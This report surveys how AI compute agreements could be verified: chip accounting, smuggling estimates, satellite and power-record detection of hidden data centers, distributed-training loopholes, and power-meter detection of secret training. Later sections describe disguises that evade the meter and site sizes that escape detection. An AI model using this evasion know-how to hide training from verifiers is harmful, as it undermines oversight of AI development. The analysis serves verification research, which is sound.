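Parts of the technology already work. Transformer reports that modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically and that developers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account.

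On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can check the identity and location of GPUs. The software runs on more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that CoreWeave, a single American cloud company, had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. The software sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia would use the software to confirm where chips are during US government inspections and has not announced penalties for customers who don't comply.

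The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill (Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

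The act may not lead to many delay checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also accepted periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips. If the final rules are equally flexible, exporters could choose on-site audits instead, even though smugglers have deceived such auditors before.

The Commerce Department has tightened its own rules. Since November 2026 it has required licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also requires a license before a data center in any country gives a Chinese company remote access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Malaysia plans to require its data centers to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule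 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

These measures would create only the part of a registry that interests the US government. They are meant to keep American chips out of China, so they do not cover Huawei's chips or chips that stay in the United States. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Under an agreement between the two countries, Chinese inspectors would mainly want to know about the computing power in the United States.

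### How many chips have a known owner

The best public accounts come from Epoch AI, a research group with no access to any registry. It estimates the number of chips sold from chipmakers' revenue and typical prices, then uses company statements and analysts' estimates to divide them among buyers. Where it can, it checks the results against electrical capacity. For example, CoreWeave added about 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other computing equipment, which is close to what engineers expect for H100s.

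In mid-2026 Koopmanschap and Barten cited Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these as individual chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as several H100s. Google held about 5 million, and five American companies together held over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI had not traced to a company, it attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole. Small companies and unknown owners held the other 3.4 million.

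Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal who uses it or where it is. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the chips they use appear under the names of cloud companies. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. The figures also leave out unsold stock, which for Nvidia was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and still count chips that owners have retired.

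These estimates are too rough to reveal a secret project by subtraction. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent (Epoch AI's *Changelog*). That error is equivalent to a hundred clusters of 10,000 H100s, so detecting one missing cluster of that size would require counting individual serial numbers.

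The totals, which are for the end of 2025, also go out of date quickly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the world's stock has grown at the same rate as sales, it will be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

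This growth makes it urgent to start a registry, because every chip sold before then has to be found or declared later. At the same rate of growth, chips that existed when the registry began would make up only about 16 percent of the stock two years later. But their number would fall only as they broke down, and a secret project could still use the working ones.

### What smugglers have moved

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, have been an unplanned test of how well governments and companies can track the chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence that it is between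 290,000 and 1.6 million. That estimate equals about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the alleged cases, then adjusted the total down for allegations that might be false and up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both calculations depend on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had discovered about a quarter of the smuggling, a rate it based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It allowed for a rate from 10 to 80 percent.

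The known cases vary greatly in size and in how firmly anyone has proved them.

| Case | Quantity | Who made it public | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight smuggling networks, 2024 | Deals of over $100 million each | Journalists at The Information | Participants' accounts and evidence they supplied |
| Black-market sales in China, April to July 2025 | Over $1 billion | *Financial Times* | Journalists' investigation |
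| Janford Realtor, a front company | About 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | US prosecutors, November 2025 | Charges against four people |
| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | US prosecutors | Plea deal |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Bloomberg | Unproven; the chips may not have gone to China |
| Super Micro, an American server maker | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | US prosecutors, March 2026 | Charges against three people |

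Prosecutors accused a Super Micro senior vice president, a sales manager and a contractor of sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department had stopped shipments to that company long before the charges became public. By October 2026, a court had convicted a Super Micro contractor of smuggling, according to *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026).

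The Megaspeed case is the closest example to chip accounting. Bloomberg's reporters found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia, checking the company's sites, had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Like a gap in a registry, the difference of about 50,000 is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of them reached China.

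Trade statistics allow a similar comparison between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also arise because customs offices classify goods differently or disagree about where a shipment started. The Chinese figure was available because Chinese customs officers had no reason to hide the imports. Selling these chips is legal in China, even if exporting them there broke US rules.

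That makes it hard to predict how many chips would leak under an agreement. If China agreed to limit its computing power, its police could close the open market where dealers now sell smuggled chips, and most small buyers would probably lose their supply. But if the Chinese government itself wanted a secret cluster, it could buy through the same shell companies, keep the chips off the market where journalists found them, and omit the imports from its customs statistics. An American government that wanted to cheat would not need smugglers, because most of the world's AI chips are already in the United States.

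## Finding undeclared data centers from outside

Chips missing from every registry still need a building with electricity and cooling. Analysts can look for such buildings in satellite images, aerial photographs and public records without the owner's permission. They have become good at measuring large data centers that nobody is hiding. Finding a small or disguised one is much harder, and there is little public evidence on how often analysts would succeed.

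### What a data center looks like

Epoch AI, which keeps a public catalog of AI data centers, recognizes them by a combination of features. Cooling units, visible as boxes with fans on top, stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows along the walls, and a nearby substation connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that a warehouse can have the same size and the same flat, pale roof, but it has trucks and loading areas along its edges instead. These features vary by country. In China, for example, the substation often stands inside its own building, with only the cables showing.

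The size of a substation can also suggest how much power a site uses. The local utility had said that one new substation at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis had a capacity of 150 megawatts. Another substation there looked about as large, so an analyst could assume it had a similar capacity, and the utility's later figures agreed.

Construction is easier to follow than operation because the site changes every month until the data center is finished and hardly changes afterward. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and in August the steel was still nearing completion. Satellite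 companies keep their old images, so analysts who become suspicious of a finished building can study its construction. They may even be able to estimate from the foundations how many rows of computers the building holds.

Thermal cameras can help show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu (2025) demonstrated them with an image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from its cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and bitcoin computers give off heat around the clock just as AI chips do, so an analyst could not tell from the heat alone which kind of site it was.

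Public records supply some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need a permit that lists the number of generators and their power. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the total capacity roughly indicates the site's peak power, though less reliably at the largest new sites. Baker and colleagues would also consult suppliers, since a data center contains many specialized components besides chips. An order for dozens of large chillers with no declared destination would be worth asking about. A government hiding a data center would presumably keep such records from the public.

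### Epoch AI's catalog

Epoch AI usually learns about a data center from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media before looking for it in images. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there as Amazon's because the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch has also found some data centers by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, the analysts came across others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

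They then estimate each site's power from its cooling equipment. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, predicts how much heat one unit can remove from such features as its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is

IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less exact, and Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.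 The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

To estimate computing capacity from power, an analyst also has to know or guess which chips are inside. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. It puts the site's IT power for AI at up to 286 megawatts, 30 percent of the power of Colossus 2, the Memphis site with the most computing capacity in the catalog. But it estimates the site's computing capacity at only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's, partly because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. Assuming Nvidia chips would have overstated the site's computing capacity by a factor of about four.

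The catalog covered 13 American sites when it opened in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It now covers 96, some of them in other countries, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, up from an earlier figure of about 15 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval for the 46 percent estimate is 30 to 79 percent.

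If the world has around 50 million H100-equivalents, more than 20 million are probably in buildings that the catalog leaves out. Most of these are likely in ordinary data centers that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Some large buildings are also hard to analyze, because Amazon's standard design, for example, can house tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

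The catalog's coverage is therefore a poor guide to the chance of finding a secret site, whose owner would not announce it in a press release. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers without already knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. It says automated searching is still mostly an idea.

### How small is too small to find

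Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a data center must be to go undetected. They divided the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems. "Preventing escape" means making sure that monitored chips are not used to break the rules. "Preventing acquisition" means keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored owners. "Detecting hidden capacity" means finding existing chips that are outside the monitoring system. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that preventing escape received the most attention.

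They expect governments to be able to prevent escape and acquisition even if an agreement sets a very low limit on computing. Inspectors would monitor each chip and could, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole building. Chip accounting would cover new chips. Hidden capacity gets harder to detect as the limit falls, because a smaller site has weaker signatures and resembles many more buildings. If chip accounting worked perfectly, verifiers would need to find hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, but any chips they missed could stay in use for years.

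The table shows what a verifier would face at four sizes of data center. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per H100, less than the 1.4 kilowatts used earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Typical cooling | Similar sites | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Large bitcoin mines, smelters | Difficult to conceal, but concealment cannot be ruled out |
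| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centers, paper mills, chemical plants | Mostly detectable unless somebody hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses | No distinctive outward sign |

The change below 10 megawatts comes mainly from cooling. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field, yet they give off 10 megawatts of heat. Operators remove that much heat with large water-cooled chillers or cooling towers, which cool water by evaporating some of it. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so they usually stand beside or on top of much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters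 have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A row of tall cooling towers next to a small building is therefore a good reason to look more closely.

A data center with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A data center with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container, cooled by the kind of packaged unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Sharper images of the cooling equipment would not help identify these data centers, because ordinary buildings use the same equipment.

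Some evidence for the 10-megawatt figure comes from a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

These results are weaker than they sound. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of data centers above 10 megawatts. If there were ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, even with a perfect score. If there were 30, it could be as low as 90 percent. The four misses are even weaker evidence, because a program that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms.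 A program that searched a whole country would have to reject a huge number of factories and warehouses for every data center it found.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single open analysis. The analysis suggests that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may also be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. The threshold also applies only to sites that nobody has tried to hide. They think verifiers could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They suggest that chip accounting could set a rough upper limit, since the owners of only about a million chips would remain unknown. That limit would not cover chips that a known owner moved to a secret building.

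The amount of computing that fits below 10 megawatts is also growing. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site with 16 megawatts of IT power and 20,000 H100-equivalents. At that efficiency, 10 megawatts would support 12,500 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks. A site with only 1,000 H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in a month, so an agreement with that limit could not rely on satellites to find violations.

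### Why power records do not identify AI

If power companies share their records, analysts can search for customers whose consumption barely changes between day and night. Data centers run continuously, while most offices and shops use much less electricity at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

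At 1 megawatt, the list of possible sites grows to include cold-storage warehouses, large hospitals and somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers. Millions of businesses in the United States alone use about 100 kilowatts.

Power records are more useful together with images. A building that looks like a small warehouse but uses 10 megawatts day and night would be worth visiting. But the power company has to cooperate, and its records may not include a site that generates its own electricity. Generating that much power also produces outward signs, as xAI's gas turbines in Memphis showed. Network traffic is an even weaker clue than power records, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building.

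### Underwater, underground or in an ordinary building

A state hiding a very large data center would have to hide its heat as well as the building. The sea could absorb that heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a leading model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Small underwater data centers already exist. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel cylinder on the seabed near Orkney, Scotland, where they used 240 kilowatts. The cluster in the study would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much, and would be spread over 75 to 100 larger capsules.

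Power and cooling would be manageable. Existing submarine cables carry far more electricity than the data center would need. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, training on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the problem by unplugging a connector, cleaning it and plugging it back in. Underwater, the operator would have to raise the capsule or install a lot of spare equipment in advance.

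If a state managed to build such a cluster, satellites would have trouble finding it. Today's commercial capsules sit about 35 meters deep, where ocean currents would usually spread the heat so widely that any surface warming would be indistinguishable from natural variation. But Teague and colleagues estimate that the water in a calm lake would warm by roughly 0.7 to 2.4 degrees Celsius. An underwater microphone might also detect the hum of the capsules' transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. However, a microphone that close would normally have to be in the country's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch.

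The best chance of detection would come during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that the cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help spot any that stop broadcasting. Analysts could also watch the few shipyards that can make suitable capsules. After construction, ships would keep returning to the site for repairs.

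Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Technicians could reach the machines, and the digging for an underground site could pass for mining. An ordinary building would be easiest to hide, because equipment and staff could arrive without attracting attention. Such sites might be easier to detect once they were running, but Teague and colleagues think their less conspicuous construction would probably make up for that. This is a reasonable judgment, though they did not estimate detection rates for the sites on land.

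Seismic sensors can sometimes detect digging or the vibration of machinery underground. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. An ordinary building on the surface would still have to release its heat, and at 100 megawatts its operator would need a convincing industrial explanation for it.

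### Training spread over many sites

Remote detection is much less effective if a developer does not need one large site. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of the data and combine their results after every step, so they all continue with the same version of the model. For a model with 100 billion two-byte weights, each exchange involves about 200 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each group needs a connection of about 160 gigabits per second, which is practical inside a data center but expensive between distant ones. If the groups combine their results only once every 500 steps, they need about 0.3 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business internet connection can carry.

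Published experiments show that this can work for small models. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes tests from 2023 and 2024 that cut communication about 500-fold and performed about as well as standard training. The models had between 100 million and 1 billion weights, and the tests used four servers with eight H100s each. Those 32 chips would take about 25 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reported in February that Google DeepMind had found a way to make distributed training 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. Clark warned that such advances undermine policies that depend on monitoring large data centers.

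The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since found a loophole in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which its own researchers wrote. A cheat could spread thousands of chips over sites that each stay below the registration limit of 16 H100s. The treaty forbids connecting such sites for joint training, but a verifier who found one might be unable to prove it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation that extrapolated from published experiments to larger scales than anyone had tried.

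The simulation led MIRI to propose that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have much more memory for the same computing power, so fewer of them would fit under the new limit. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and multiply the number of sites needed by five. Technicians would then have to visit each of the network's tens of thousands of sites. MIRI considers such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret, given whistleblowers, chip accounting and inspections.

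That is plausible for a private group that has to stay below the registration limit everywhere, but a cheating government could leave larger sites off the register. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would have as much computing power as one site that satellites would probably find, yet each would need only as much cooling as a hospital. More sites would give verifiers more chances, and if they had a 10 percent chance of finding each one, they would find at least one of the ten about 65 percent of the time. Even then, they might have found only a tenth of the chips. Whistleblowers and chip accounting could still work, as Baker and colleagues note.

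A developer could also rent chips in legal data centers and divide a forbidden training run among several accounts. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after money launderers' practice of splitting a large payment to stay below the amount that banks must report. They argue that cloud companies could probably detect it, because they already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. A company would first flag any job that exceeded a fairly low threshold for total computing, speed or internal data traffic. It would then add up the customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged data. If the combined total or speed was too high, an inspector would investigate.

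The speed threshold would be low enough that a training run staying below it would need at least three years to reach the computing limit. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be about 2,600 H100s running continuously. A customer could disguise the training with extra activity, but this would not reduce the computing the company recorded. The low thresholds would also flag many innocent jobs. Seferis and Fist accept this because so few customers can afford to train leading models.

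Their method fails if the separate jobs hardly need to communicate, for example if a developer can train parts of a model independently and join them at the end. It also adds up jobs customer by customer, so cloud companies would have to recognize when several apparently unrelated customers were fronts for the same developer. Shell companies have already deceived chip sellers. The cloud companies would also have to share records with each other or with a regulator, across borders if necessary. Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not test it on real jobs. Even if the method works, it applies only to rented chips, so it would not detect a government training a model in its own data center.

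## Detecting hidden training with power meters at declared data centers

A government that declares a data center may still refuse to let foreign inspectors read the code or examine the models inside. Suppose it says the site only runs finished models for customers, and it will accept a meter on the power supply but nothing more. That rules out random checks of the chips, which need more access. The meter might still show whether the site is secretly training a model, though it would reveal nothing about undeclared sites.

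The verifier would own the meter, and the operator could not alter its readings. Baker and colleagues see this as the main advantage of sensors outside the chips. Engineers can also add these sensors to existing buildings and make them from parts the verifier trusts. They are less precise than monitoring inside the chips because they measure only side effects of the computing. Keeping the error small might take one sensor per chip, for a total of millions. One per rack, or one for the whole building, would be far cheaper but less exact. Baker and colleagues treat power readings as a supplement to other checks, since readings that reveal training cannot show what kind of model is being trained.

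### The rhythm of training

In ordinary training, each round of computing ends with the chips exchanging results. They use nearly their maximum power while computing and much less during the exchange. Since every chip has to wait for the slowest one, thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together, about once a second.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that the power draw of a cluster of 100,000 H100s could swing by 66.7 megawatts in each round, assuming the chips drop almost to idle during the exchange. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses a more cautious model, built from published measurements, in which power falls by about 30 percent.

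Power use during inference also fluctuates, sometimes by a lot, but mostly without such a rhythm. Customers send requests at irregular times, and the software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step.

Grid engineers have already observed these rhythms. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion, in which data center load rose and fell about 0.4 times a second. Dominion's engineers at first mistook the swings for a stability problem in the grid.

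### Measurements on single chips

The first experiments looked at individual chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training and teaching the classifier to recognize the disguises. In the last round, they designed the disguises knowing how the previous version of the classifier worked. The updated classifier caught only 43 to 87 percent of this disguised training when it had not learned from that type of disguise. All these results depend on accurate readings, and an operator who controls the software could send false ones.

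A probe outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. The probe took 10 million readings a second, for five seconds at a time, while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other programs. Their classifier identified the type of work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the brief update to the model's weights, which never happens during inference.

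Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time without having been trained on that disguise. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, until they added a rule specifically for detecting the weight update, which raised the rate to at least 98 percent. They wrote that rule to fix a known weakness, so a new disguise might evade it more often.

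### A simulated data center

A building's power meter is slower than a probe on a chip and measures thousands of chips at once, which blurs details such as the weight update. But it should pick up the chips' shared rhythm much better, because the rhythm is stronger when chips have to wait for one another. On a single A100, which had no other chips to wait for, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4 percent.

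In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a building's meter could detect this rhythm. They simulated the readings because companies keep measurements from real training clusters private. Their simulated training runs follow Ko and Zhu's model, with each round lasting between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. They added a slow drift because real training changes speed when chips overheat or network links become congested.

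Each simulated site had one main job that took up 90 percent of the AI load, alongside four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust existing models. The main job was training at cheating sites and inference at honest ones. The detector therefore had to find a large training run among several small ones.

An ordinary test for a rhythm looks for a peak at one fixed frequency. This caught 98 percent of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent once the rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a wandering tone. The method, called a Viterbi tracker, has three steps:

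1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength in that frame.
3. It picks one frequency per frame to form the path with the highest score.

The score is

(total strength along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

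The strengths are on a logarithmic scale, and moving to a neighboring frequency counts as one step. The penalty for each step allows the path to follow a slow drift but makes it less likely to jump between unrelated peaks. Training leaves a strong, continuous line for the path to follow, while inference leaves only scattered peaks. In one example, an inference site scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

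When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of them from a single five-minute window, even with extreme drift, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it detected only a third of the runs. Electricity bills would not work because they total use over much longer periods.

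### Adding up the evidence over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window would produce about three false alarms a day at every site with no hidden training. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows into a single test that can run for as long as the verifier likes.

They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated honest windows. The share of honest windows that score at least as high is the p-value, p. The test starts at 1 and multiplies its running total by

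1 ÷ (2√p)

for each new window. A window with a typical honest score has a p of 0.5 and multiplies the total by about 0.7. One in the top 1 percent multiplies it by 5. If a window scores higher than all 5,000 honest ones, it multiplies the total by about 35. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, so two such windows in a row are enough, and an undisguised run could trigger an alarm within ten minutes.

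At an honest site the multiplier averages 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that the total ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

### What hiding costs

An operator who knows about the meter can disturb the timing of the rounds, change the shape of the power swings or mix in other work. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight such methods across 46 settings, and the tracker still caught at least 95 percent of windows in 43 of them. Making the rounds irregular was the most effective way to evade the tracker. Doing this with pauses wastes chip time, while methods that keep the chips busy cause the model to learn less from the same amount of computing.

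The table shows the two most effective disguises. The last column gives the extra computing a small model needed to perform as well as one trained normally.

| Disguise | Windows that escaped detection | Runs caught within a day | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Second most effective | 55% | 100%, all within six hours | 267% |

A sensible cheat would choose the first, which adds less training time and is harder to detect. After Kimpson and colleagues adjusted the training settings to suit it, the extra training time fell to 81 percent, so a run that would normally take 30 days would take about 54 on the same chips. They measured the extra time for both on a model with only 30 million weights. By a common rule of thumb, training that model took about a hundred-millionth of the 10^25 FLOP used to train a leading model in 2024, so the extra time at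 full scale could be quite different.

The 87 percent figure probably overstates the chance of catching an operator who knows how the detector works. Kimpson and colleagues gave each of their 200 disguised runs a random rhythm, and the runs that escaped detection had rhythms within a particular range. For 25 of the runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would not catch them however long it ran. Such an operator could choose a rhythm from that range. The operator would still have to pay for the extra computing, so the meter would make even undetected cheating more expensive.

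### Where the rhythm test could fail

These results come entirely from simulated readings. The training part of the simulation has some support from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real data. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher. A verifier would have to set the threshold for each site using readings taken when the site was known not to be training.

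Computing work other than training can produce a similar rhythm in power use. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not real training, including a repetitive scientific program and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Their classifiers wrongly labeled each one as training at least 97 percent of the time. Processing a large batch of documents with a finished model might also be mislabeled. Chips can create rhythms too, as when the power-management system on an A100 produced one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, a range that includes the frequency Dominion recorded. A verifier could keep a list of known harmless rhythms for each site, but an operator who knew the list could change a training run's rhythm to match one of them.

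The test works only for synchronous training, in which the chips keep in step. Groups of chips that rarely exchange results, as in training spread over many sites, may drift out of step. The simulations also don't show how small a training run the meter could detect beside a large inference service. The tracker detected main runs that used only a fifth of the AI load, but the rest of that load was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs rather than inference.

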